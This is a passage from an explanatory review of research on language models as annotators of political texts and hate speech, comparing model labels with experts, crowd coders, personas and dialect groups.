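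These newer studies measured support, votes, or the quality of an argument or text, and none asked a model to apply a codebook. They are therefore good evidence that current models respond to sources, but weaker evidence of how much a source affects a label such as "opposes immigration".

### When a name is legitimate evidence

Whether a model is biased when it responds to the name depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." From a left-wing party this probably means helping immigrants, and from a right-wing party it probably means restricting immigration. A reader who knew the party but ignored it would lose the best available clue to what the writer meant.

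Bayes' rule describes how much a name should count. If a statement is either restrictive or supportive, and its wording depends only on which of the two the writer means, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{restrictive} \mid \text{words, party})}{\Pr(\text{supportive} \mid \text{words, party})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{words} \mid \text{restrictive})}{\Pr(\text{words} \mid \text{supportive})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{restrictive} \mid \text{party})}{\Pr(\text{supportive} \mid \text{party})}$$

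The words "take care of the situation" fit both meanings about equally, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the odds depend mostly on the party's record. If nine in ten of a party's statements on immigration have been restrictive, the odds are nine to one that this one is too. A demand to admit more refugees is so much more likely from someone who supports immigration that the party's name should hardly matter.

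The models in the Austrian study only partly followed this rule. The Llama models, and to a lesser degree the GPT models, were more likely than people to change a neutral label to positive for the Greens or negative for the Freedom Party. That is reasonable if the neutral label meant that the sentence was unclear. But the GPT models were also more likely than people to change a positive label to neutral when the Freedom Party's name appeared, even though the wording had been clear enough for a positive label without the name.

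Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that party names can improve labels if a model's assumptions about the parties are correct, but point out that nobody can inspect what a model has learned about each party. Its knowledge may also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their invented people with Spanish opinion surveys from before and after June 2024, gpt-oss-20b's knowledge cutoff. In all 23 surveys up to that month, left, centre and right respondents ranked the three leaders in the same order as the corresponding invented people. Right-wing respondents have since moved towards Abascal, and their ranking matched in only 4 of the 20 surveys from January 2025 onwards. The surveys can't prove that the cutoff caused the mismatch, but a model that relied on old reputations to label new texts would make this kind of error.

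Loi argues more broadly that who makes a claim is part of the evidence when readers cannot verify the claim themselves. A conservative institute's case for a carbon tax, for example, may deserve extra credit because the institute has something to lose by making it. But Loi objects that models apply no stated or consistent rule for weighing sources. In a small exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's borrowing limit when the source was a Social Democrat, because the position did not fit the party. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the source was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the argument more convincing. Loi recommends judging separately whether a source would plausibly say something, how credible the source is and how strong the argument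 is.

A name is legitimate context when the aim is to work out what the speaker meant, as in a guide to one party's manifesto or a study of coded language whose meaning depends on who uses it. It may even be necessary if the codebook's labels depend on who is speaking, for example if a minister's threat is coded differently from a private citizen's.

The name should not affect the label when researchers want to compare what parties say. If a coder uses each party's reputation to interpret unclear statements, the labels will show the expected differences between parties because the coder assumed them. Relying on reputation can also hide change over time. Suppose that 90% of a party's ambiguous statements were restrictive ten years ago and 60% are now. A coder who always chooses the more likely meaning will label all of them restrictive in both periods, so the study will show no change. The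 name also should not affect the label when a platform has promised to apply the same rule to the same words, or when researchers want to know what a text conveys to readers who don't know its author.

Removing the names brings the labels closer to that standard but doesn't guarantee it. In the Spanish experiment, Abascal's own posts received an average response of −0.35 even when no author was given, compared with 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. The invented people may have objected to what the posts said, or the model may have recognised the author despite being told not to guess.

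## Do models and people judge political texts and governments differently?

No official record shows how left-wing a manifesto is or how free a country's press is, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of experts or trained coders. Models have placed parties on policy scales very close to where experts place them. On some other tasks, models' answers have differed from people's in the same direction for most of the texts or countries.

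### Party positions and political leaning

Kenneth Benoit, who led the earlier project that had crowd workers code British manifestos, has since used language models for similar work. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to place 235 European manifestos, written in 21 languages, on six policy scales. Each model first wrote a short English summary of what the manifesto said about an issue. All three models then scored every summary from 1 to 7, once from instructions alone and once with worked examples. The manifesto's final score on that issue was the average of these 18 scores.

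The researchers compared the estimates with surveys in which country experts had placed the same parties on the same issues. Experts disagree with one another, so they also repeatedly split a panel of experts in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings. This correlation is a rough upper limit for the model, which can't reasonably be expected to match experts much better than other experts do.

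| Issue | Correlation between models and experts | Correlation between two halves of an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Public services or lower taxes | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

On the first four issues, the models' scores were also distributed much like the experts', which is good evidence against a general shift to the left or right. The last two correlations were less stable. In another run three months apart, they were 0.76 for the environment and 0.40 for decentralisation.

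The models rated parties as more favourable than the experts did to decentralisation and, to a lesser extent, to environmental protection. Three other models, all with downloadable weights, also matched the experts poorly on decentralisation. The manifestos may explain the gap, because nearly all of them support some form of decentralisation, and the Manifesto Project's human coders found almost no statements against it. The surveys asked experts about the parties in general, so the experts could also consider positions that a party prefers not to publish. The models therefore look biased when compared with the expert surveys, but not when compared with people who read the manifestos.

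The models also differed in how they summarized manifestos that didn't mention an issue. GPT-4o's summaries often gave a position inferred from the party's overall ideology, while Claude's and Gemini's were more likely to report only that there was no explicit position. On immigration, 42% of the scores from Claude's summaries were missing, compared with 24% of those from GPT-4o's. Experts also have to choose between inferring a position and giving none. Of 58 specialists who answered a survey on British parties, only 29 rated the immigration policy of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. GPT-4o's inferences may often be correct, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what parties had put in writing.

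To check whether the models were using information about parties from their training, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. This suggests that the names had little effect on scoring, but the models had written the summaries from manifestos that still contained them. Scores for one group of parties could also have shifted slightly but consistently without lowering the correlation much.

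One of their tests checked the estimates against coalition theory, without assuming that either experts or models were correct. Most theories predict that a coalition's agreed policy will fall between the positions of its member parties, since otherwise every member would gain from moving it. Across 23 coalition agreements and six issues, the models' estimates matched this prediction 64% of the time, against 38% for estimates calculated from hand-coded sentences. Decentralisation was again the exception, with 43% for the models and 61% for the hand-coded estimates. The result favours the models overall, but the hand-coded estimates may have done worse because of the formula that turns counts of sentences into a position, rather than because coders misread the sentences.

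A second study found close agreement between people and models on political leaning, but its test was much weaker. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025), 33 people, most of them academics, and seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, rated the same 25 sentences from 1 (strongly left-leaning) to 5 (strongly right-leaning). The average rating was 2.89 for people and 2.82 for models, a difference that could be due to chance. The models also agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80) than the people did (0.55).

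Bojić and colleagues chose sentences to cover the whole scale, and many were easy to place, such as a demand for universal healthcare or a call for lower taxes. Anyone who recognised the obvious cases would probably have averaged near 3. The average also can't show whether a model placed left-wing sentences too far left and right-wing sentences too far right, because those errors would cancel out. This may have happened, since the models' ratings were more spread out than the people's (a standard deviation of 1.73 against 1.53).

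### How agreement can hide a difference

An invented example with three sentences shows what averages and correlations leave out. All ratings use the same five-point scale from left to right.

| Coder | Left-wing sentence | Centrist sentence | Right-wing sentence | Average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | |
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |

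Model A places every sentence one point too far left by the people's standard. Model B has the right average but exaggerates the difference between the sides. Both have a perfect correlation with the people, because correlation measures only how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. In general, a model's rating $y_i$ of text $i$ can be written in terms of the human rating $x_i$ as

$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i$$

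where $a$ moves all the ratings up or down, $b$ stretches or compresses them, and $e_i$ is whatever is left over. If there is no leftover error, the correlation is 1 for any value of $a$ and any positive value of $b$. The average difference between model and people is $a + (b-1)\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average human rating. For Model B, $a$ is −3 and $b$ is 2, so this difference is zero even though two of its three ratings are wrong.

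Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, found a real case that resembles Model A. They studied V-Dem, a large dataset in which country experts rate political conditions around the world. In one question, experts rate media bias against the opposition from 0, where the media cover only the official party or have no political coverage, to 4, where they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially.

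The researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the wording of 53 such questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. The models received no documents about the countries, so they had to rely on their training. V-Dem published its ratings for 2023 after the training data of both models ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

For each country, Weidmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' across the 53 questions. It averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama, and was as high as 0.88 and 0.81 in some countries. The models' ratings therefore partly reflected which institutions were stronger or weaker within a country. But GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts in about 80% of countries, and its ratings were 0.28 points lower on average. Llama gave higher ratings in 97% of countries, by an average of half a point. On a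 scale with four or five steps, that could mean a one-step difference on every second question, such as whether officials steal public money "often" or "occasionally".

Both models were close to the experts on countries where the experts agreed. Where the experts disagreed, the gaps were larger, and GPT-4o was usually more pessimistic than the experts and Llama more optimistic. Part of this pattern may come from the scales, because when a country is at the very top or bottom, experts have little room to disagree and models have little room to err in one of the two directions.

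The questions that look hardest to answer did not always have the largest errors. Llama rated El Salvador too high on matters that are fairly easy to observe, such as whether the government bans parties, as well as on subtler ones, such as how income affects political power. For Niger, Llama's ratings were close to the experts', while GPT-4o gave lower ratings on all questions. A lack of information about obscure institutions would not be enough to explain these results.

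The experts may not be right either. Political scientists debate whether the apparent worldwide decline of democracy partly reflects growing pessimism among the people who rate it. If the experts are too pessimistic, Llama's higher ratings could be closer to the truth and GPT-4o's even further from it than they appear. However, the two models were nearly 0.8 points apart on average, so at least one of them must have a consistent lean even if the experts are wrong.

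Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1 points, because one model was pessimistic and the other optimistic, and their biases mostly cancelled out. Two optimistic models would have produced an optimistic average, and a researcher can't tell whether two models lean in opposite directions without some human ratings to compare them with.

### Errors that models share

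In the YouTube study by Stolwijk and colleagues, the disagreements between models and people about which replies were rational did not cancel out in this way. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and two versions of Llama 3. Four of the five prompts used the original study's codebook or a rewording of it, and the fifth used another project's instructions for crowd workers.

On about a fifth of the replies, all 20 combinations of model and prompt matched the human label. If 20 coders each had an 85% chance of matching the human label, and their errors were independent, they would all match it on about 4% of replies (0.85^20). Some replies must therefore have been easier to label than others.

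The researchers tested this and other explanations with four sets of 20 simulated coders, each 85% accurate:

| Simulated coders start from | Where they make random errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The human label | All replies | Too few replies with full agreement, and too few where many coders reject the human label |
| The human label | The harder four fifths | Right amount of full agreement, but still too few replies where many reject the human label |
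| The models' most common label | All replies | Too few replies with full agreement |
| The models' most common label | The harder four fifths | Closest to the real models |

In the last two sets, the 85% measures agreement with the models' most common label. The fourth set's closer fit suggests that the models shared errors, but we can't tell from it whether their idea of rationality was better than the human coders'. If the coders had carelessly mislabelled some replies, 20 accurate models would all have disagreed with them on those same replies.

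The shared difference affected the answer to a research question. The human labels showed no detectable correlation between whether a video was satire and whether the replies to it were rational. All the models' labels showed a positive correlation, and most of these correlations differed significantly from the human result. Only the prompt from the other project gave results that did not differ significantly, though its F1 scores were not consistently better.

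In the labels for whether a reply was conservative, higher F1 scores also tended to accompany results further from the human one. To see how this can happen, suppose people label 200 of 1,000 replies to satire as rational, and 200 of 1,000 replies to other videos.

| | Coder with more errors | Coder with fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Satire: rational replies found (of 200) | 100 | 180 |
| Satire: other replies called rational (of 800) | 100 | 100 |
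| Other videos: rational replies found (of 200) | 100 | 120 |
| Other videos: other replies called rational (of 800) | 100 | 20 |
| F1 for "rational" | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Replies to satire called rational | 20% | 28% |
| Replies to other videos called rational | 20% | 14% |

The first coder makes 400 errors, but they are the same in both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. The second coder makes only 220, but its labels would lead a researcher to conclude that replies to satire are twice as likely to be rational.

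Stolwijk and colleagues argue that mistakes in the human labels can't explain the link between F1 and bias, because the F1 scores already include those mistakes. This argument isn't conclusive, because random human errors would weaken any real correlation between satire and rationality. A better model could therefore agree more with the human labels overall and still produce labels with a stronger correlation. The link also appeared only in comparisons within a concept, and F1 and bias had no significant relationship when the researchers pooled all five concepts they had studied. Choosing the model with the highest F1 did not make the result safer, but these findings don't show that better models are generally more biased.

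### Sentiment and bias in the news

Chatterjee's *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* found that models can exaggerate a pattern also present in human labels, much as Model B does in the invented example. The study used 9,830 articles from AllSides, a website whose in-house experts classify news articles as left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini classified the same articles without worked examples, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on human labels produced a third set of labels.

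Chatterjee then estimated how much sentiment towards a topic affected each set of ideology labels. Llama scored the people and concepts in each article from −1 (strongly negative) to +1 (strongly positive), and software combined these scores by topic. The estimation method, double machine learning, predicts an article's sentiment and ideology label from its mix of topics, then relates the parts of each that the topics didn't predict. This helps separate the effect of writing favourably about Donald Trump from the effect of writing about him at all. Left was coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, so an effect of 0.1 means a shift of a tenth of a category to the right.

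The table compares the labels' overall agreement with the experts and the effect of moving from fairly negative coverage of Trump (25th percentile) to fairly positive coverage (75th percentile) in 1,424 articles.

| Source of ideology labels | Macro F1 against experts | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides experts | | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.255 |
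| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 0.316 |

The two models without fine-tuning linked sentiment to ideology about twice as strongly as the experts did. In another analysis, of all the articles, the effect of Trump sentiment was 0.106 with Llama's labels, 0.043 with the experts' and 0.045 with the fine-tuned model's. Llama exaggerated more than GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning, despite a slightly higher F1 score, so a researcher would not have detected the exaggeration from the F1 score.

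These estimates are uncertain. The 95% range for the experts in the table runs from just below zero to 0.270, which includes the untrained GPT-4o-mini's estimate. The direction of the effect was more reliable. Favourable coverage of Trump or the Republican Party moved all four sets of labels to the right, and favourable coverage of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare moved them all to the left. For the White House and defence, only Llama's labels showed a significant effect, in the opposite direction from the estimates for the other three.

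Another problem with the comparison with Llama is that Llama produced both the sentiment scores and one set of ideology labels, and nobody checked its sentiment scores against human judgement. If Llama mistakes a sarcastic attack on Trump for praise, it may score the article as positive and also label it right-wing, which strengthens the link between sentiment and ideology in its labels. The experts would recognise the sarcasm and label the article left-wing, which weakens the link in theirs. Chatterjee ran the two tasks in separate sessions, but the same model could still misread the same article twice.

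GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to measure the sentiment, also exaggerated the effect before fine-tuning. A quirk of Llama is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the two models may misread some of the same articles, as the models in the YouTube study probably did. Fine-tuning on human labels taught GPT-4o-mini how much weight to give sentiment and reduced the exaggeration.

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a harder question about the news and found only moderate agreement with people. The study used headlines and Facebook posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, published between October 2023 and January 2024. Three researchers sorted them into seven categories, including biased against Israel, biased against Palestine, biased against both, and unbiased. The three agreed well,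 with a kappa between 0.65 and 0.68, and settled their differences by discussion.

GPT-5's label matched the human label on 55% of 2,961 texts, with a kappa of 0.34. It often answered "unbiased" when a text was subtle or belonged to a rare category. Agreement may be low partly because the human coders had detailed guidelines and GPT-5 did not. The coders treated some emotive words as signs of bias when a text used them without context, such as "terrorist" for Palestinians or "occupation" for Israel, and another team could reasonably have judged these words differently. When Banik and colleagues gave GPT-5 short definitions in a smaller test, agreement did not improve, but that test contained few biased texts and used different numbers of texts for each prompt.

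A model that tends to label texts "unbiased" could still favour one side if it missed hostility to one group more often than hostility to the other. RoBERTa, a much older model, missed more than half of the texts that people considered biased against Palestine and 42% of those they considered biased against Israel. The study does not report this comparison for GPT-5, so GPT-5's result is evidence of caution rather than of a lean towards either side.

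### Models as graders of political balance

AI companies also use models to label whether their own chatbots' answers treat political views fairly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same subject from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on even-handedness, which means that both answers in a pair are equally helpful and have similar depth and evidence. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

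| Chatbot | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Because Claude graded its own answers as well as its competitors', Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation with human graders, agreement was 85%, and Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

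The 85% measures consistency among human graders, not how often Claude would give the same grade as a person. The comparison is also loose because the human graders took part in a similar evaluation rather than the same one. Simple percentages also include chance agreement, which is high when most answers are even-handed. Anthropic's documentation for its test gives a kappa of 0.76 for the two Claude graders. If this refers to the same pairs as the 94%, the graders would agree on about 75% of them by chance alone. A kappa of 0.76 is still good, but two models from one company may have learned the same idea of fairness.

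Graders from different companies sometimes applied the standard differently. In a check on 250 prompts, they disagreed most about Llama 4's answers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. People could disagree about the same cases, and a higher agreement rate between models would not show which grade was right.

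OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores ran from 0 (no bias) to 1.

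OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions made the answers less neutral than charged conservative ones did. To check the grader, OpenAI had it score example answers that illustrated the company's own rules for objectivity, and even these did not get a perfect zero. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5's grades matched people's. As in Anthropic's test, a model from the company's newest family graded that family's answers.

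Later Claude models scored similarly. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as earlier models on questions of bias and integrity. With scores this close to the maximum, small differences between models could easily reflect how the grader interprets its instructions. A direct check would have liberals and conservatives grade the same pairs of answers as the model grader, then compare the grader's disagreements with each group.

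## Whose judgement do model labels of hate speech reflect?

When coders disagree about whether a post is hate speech, most projects keep the majority's label. Doing so already favours some people's judgement, because disagreement about hate speech partly follows coders' identities and beliefs, as Sap and colleagues found among American crowd workers.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a public collection of social media posts with labels from American crowd workers. About 74% of its coders are white and 9% are Black, although Black people are the racial group that the posts target most often. If three coders were picked at random for each post, Black coders would be the majority on only about 2% of posts. A model that matches the majority labels in such a corpus mostly matches the judgement of white coders, and its accuracy score doesn't show where Black coders would have chosen a different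 label.

### How coders' identities affect their labels

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of a coder's identity depends on which group a post targets. They used a corpus of 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Coders answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether a post was hate speech. The corpus also records the groups that each post targets and the coders' age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and ideology.

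They took one group of coders at a time, such as atheists, and one kind of target, such as people with impaired hearing. On each post about that target, they compared every atheist's label with every label from a coder who was not an atheist. The atheist's label could be the same, harsher (such as "yes" against "maybe") or milder. Two measures summarise these comparisons:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{\text{harsher} - \text{milder}}{\text{harsher} + \text{milder}} \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{harsher} + \text{milder}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

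Intensity runs from −1, when the group is milder in every disagreement, to +1, when it is always harsher. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ at all. Here are two invented groups with 1,000 comparisons each:

| | Harsher | Milder | Same | Intensity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 | 900 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 250 | 150 | 600 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

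When Group A disagrees with others, it nearly always chooses the harsher label, but it seldom disagrees. Group B disagrees four times as often, and its labels in those cases are more evenly split between harsher and milder. Multiplying intensity by prevalence gives the net share of harsher labels, which is 8% for Group A and 10% for Group B. Group B would therefore raise a count of hate speech slightly more, despite its lower intensity.

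Giorgi and colleagues found statistically significant differences for 900 of the 1,950 combinations of coder group and target, though most of the differences were small. Teenagers and young adults tended to give milder labels than other coders, and middle-aged and older people gave harsher ones. Religious coders, gay coders and transgender women were also harsher, while atheists, men, lesbians and people with PhDs were milder. Coders were harsher than others about attacks on their own group in 10 of 29 comparisons, milder in 6 and not significantly different in 13.

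These differences between groups can't be treated as errors, because the corpus has no reference label to establish who is right. A group may be harsher because its members recognise an insult that other people miss. The estimates may also depend heavily on a few posts. The average post had about 3.5 coders, but the standard deviation was 27, so a few posts had very many coders and probably supplied most of the comparisons.

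### Giving a model the coders' identities

To find out whether a model could reproduce these differences, Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, a persona prompt for each coder. If a 30-year-old Christian woman with a college degree had labelled a post, they prompted Solar to label it as a person of the same description. This produced a second set of labels for the whole corpus.

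The researchers chose Solar from four small open models partly because personas changed its labels the most. Even so, only 65 of the 1,950 combinations had a significant difference, compared with 900 for people. Solar's labels changed even less when the prompts were simpler or included fewer personal details.

In 36 combinations, both the human group and the matching personas differed significantly from the rest. In these, the prevalence of bias in people and personas had a correlation of 0.49, but the correlation for intensity was −0.11. The correlation for intensity was also close to zero with the other three models. Harsher labels from a persona are therefore almost useless for predicting whether real members of that group also gave harsher labels. The two matched closely in at least one case, where men gave harsher labels than other coders to posts attacking gay people (an intensity of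 0.74) and so did the male personas (0.89).

The correlation for prevalence is weaker evidence of a resemblance than it looks. Some posts are hard to label, so any two people are likely to disagree about them, and any two versions of a prompt are likely to produce different labels. If posts about one target are more ambiguous, prevalence for that target will be higher among both people and personas, even if the personas do not resemble anyone. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 36 cases, with 95% ranges of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 for prevalence and −0.4 to 0.2 for intensity.

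### Agreement with coders from different groups

Most projects don't use personas, so it also matters whose labels an ordinary prompt reproduces. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual coders in four datasets. Coders and models judged the toxicity of social media posts, the offensiveness of online comments, the politeness of emails and the toxicity of comments by Wikipedia editors. Each model labelled each text with three different prompts.

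The researchers then estimated how a coder's gender, race and education affected the chance that a model gave the same label as that coder. All the estimates fell between 0.46 and 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 means the coder's group makes no difference. The models agreed more with white coders about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white coders about toxicity in social media posts.

Within each dataset, the three models generally leaned towards the same groups. Brown and colleagues suggest that this lean comes from the task, the texts or the pool of coders rather than from the models. Similar training could also explain why the models lean the same way, but not why the direction reverses between datasets.

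Disagreement among the human coders was a much better predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. The study measured this disagreement as entropy:

$$\text{entropy} = \frac{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}{\log n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of coders who chose label $x$, and $n$ is the number of labels. For a yes-or-no label, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the coders split evenly. Brown and colleagues point out that part of the result is arithmetic. If five coders split three to two, no label can agree with more than three of them. Texts that divide people may also be harder for a model to label.

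The study concludes that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern" when researchers use models as coders. The evidence does not fully support this, because average agreement can hide one-sided treatment of the posts that groups dispute. If two groups of coders agreed on the labels for 950 of 1,000 posts, and a model matched the second group's labels on all of the other 50, its agreement rates with the two groups would differ by only 5 percentage points.

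The analysis also did not account for whom the texts attacked, and it combined all non-white coders into one group, which could hide differences between Black, Asian and Latino coders. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that four English datasets and three models are too few to give clear evidence about bias in general.

### Dialect in the text

A model that reflects different coders' views evenly may still treat some groups of writers differently from others. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to categories such as hate, abuse and racism more often than tweets in Standard American English. They also had a higher false positive rate for the African American English tweets, which is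 stronger evidence of bias than the difference in how often they assigned these categories.

Training the classifiers on the labels may have introduced or amplified some of the bias, so the result doesn't directly measure the bias of GPT-4 or Llama 3. But it is the relevant result for a company that trains a moderation system on model labels.

Human labels had already caused the same problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on several widely used human-labelled datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American.

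When the 2019 researchers told human coders that a tweet was in African American English, the coders became significantly less likely to call it offensive. But when Okpala and Cheng mentioned dialect in model prompts, more of the African American English tweets ended up in harmful categories. The human coders may have taken the information as a reminder that a word can mean something different in another dialect. Nobody has established why mentioning dialect made the model labels worse. As with the Austrian prompts about party names, drawing a model's attention to a possible source of bias did not remove it.

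These two studies don't show whether models or people are more biased against the dialect, because they used different datasets and classifiers. If the human reference labels have the same bias, a model's measured false positive rate is too low.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied emotion rather than hate speech, but the labelling problem is similar. It took the judgement of people who speak African American English as its reference, and found that GPT and older models based on BERT wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in that dialect. People from outside the group relied on swearing as a sign of anger, much as the models did, so comparing the models with those people's labels would have hidden part of the error.

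### Labels that change with the persona

Other researchers have looked for bias by changing only the persona a model is given and counting the labels that change, which is a form of flip rate. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on 3,003 tweets and 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit. Each model labelled every text under six pairs of personas, such as a woman and someone who was not a woman. The pairs covered gender, race, religion and disability.

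The share of labels that changed ranged from 1.7% to 12.4%. For GPT-4o, it was 1.7% to 3.4% on the comments but 4.1% to 8.5% on the tweets, which the researchers had found by searching for slurs and other insults. They did not report how often labels changed when the same prompt was run again, so some of these changes may be ordinary instability.

A larger effect appears in the models' accuracy on the tweets but not in the flip rates. The table gives Llama 3.1's agreement with the majority label of three graduate students.

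| Persona | Accuracy | Opposite persona | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disability | 80.6% | No disability | 80.0% |
| Female | 78.4% | Not female | 76.1% |
| Black | 65.5% | Not Black | 68.5% |
| Muslim | 55.2% | Not Muslim | 54.8% |

Llama 3.1 was about 25 points less accurate when prompted to answer as a Muslim than as a person with a mental disability, but it did equally badly when prompted to answer as someone who was not Muslim. Mentioning religion seems to have changed many labels, whether the persona was Muslim or not. The students had labelled 69% of the tweets hateful, so a coder who called every tweet hateful would have been more accurate than the model with either religious persona. The study did not include a prompt without a persona, which would have shown how much each persona raised or lowered accuracy.

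Das and colleagues suggest that choosing the right persona can reduce bias. They link the success of the mental disability persona to the most common word in the tweets, an insult about intellectual disability. But the persona without a disability did almost as well, so the model may have been responding to the mention of disability rather than taking a disabled person's point of view.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) reports a similar test of 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The personas included genders, religions and occupations. Qwen 2.5 7B changed 0.86% of its labels between labelling as a woman and as someone who was not a woman, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% between labelling as a journalist and as someone who was not a journalist. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones.

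Stable labels were not necessarily accurate. Qwen 2.5 7B scored an F1 of only about 0.41 with the female persona. The models had to choose among six categories, including "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment", which overlap enough to confuse people too. Scores rose when the researchers removed categories, and rose most when they removed "offensive", so the low scores are partly due to the codebook.

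None of the 17 models qualified as "human-like" under the researchers' scoring system, which combined accuracy, stability and the quality of the models' explanations. Many models explained even their wrong labels fluently. The newest models tested included OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better in Bangla.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

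The studies compared different things, and they had different ideas of what an unbiased label would be.

| Study | What differed between the labels compared | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Giorgi and colleagues | The persona and the target of the post | Differences between real groups of coders |
| Brown and colleagues | The human coder's group | Each coder's own label |
| Okpala and Cheng | The dialect of the tweet | Flagging and false positive rates for the other dialect |
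| Das and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues | The persona | The same model's label with the opposite persona |

Hasan and colleagues count any label that changes with the persona as bias. By that standard, a model that ignores its persona is unbiased, but it can't reproduce the differences that Giorgi and colleagues found between real groups, so it would fail as a simulation of human coders. They describe this as a tension in the field between platforms, which want labels free of human prejudice, and researchers who simulate people and want the prejudices included.

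The results on coders' race and on dialect are compatible. A model can agree equally often with Black and white coders and still flag too many tweets in African American English if both groups also flag too many. This is plausible because Black and white workers in Sap and colleagues' first study did not differ reliably in how offensive they found such posts.

Statistical significance also makes the differences between human coders look larger than they are. With more than 135,000 labels, Giorgi and colleagues could detect small differences in hundreds of narrow combinations of coder and target. Hu and Collier (2024), cited by Brown and colleagues, found that personal characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the variation in labels. These characteristics can therefore affect labels on average but still poorly predict how one person will label one post.

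### Can personas replace a diverse panel?

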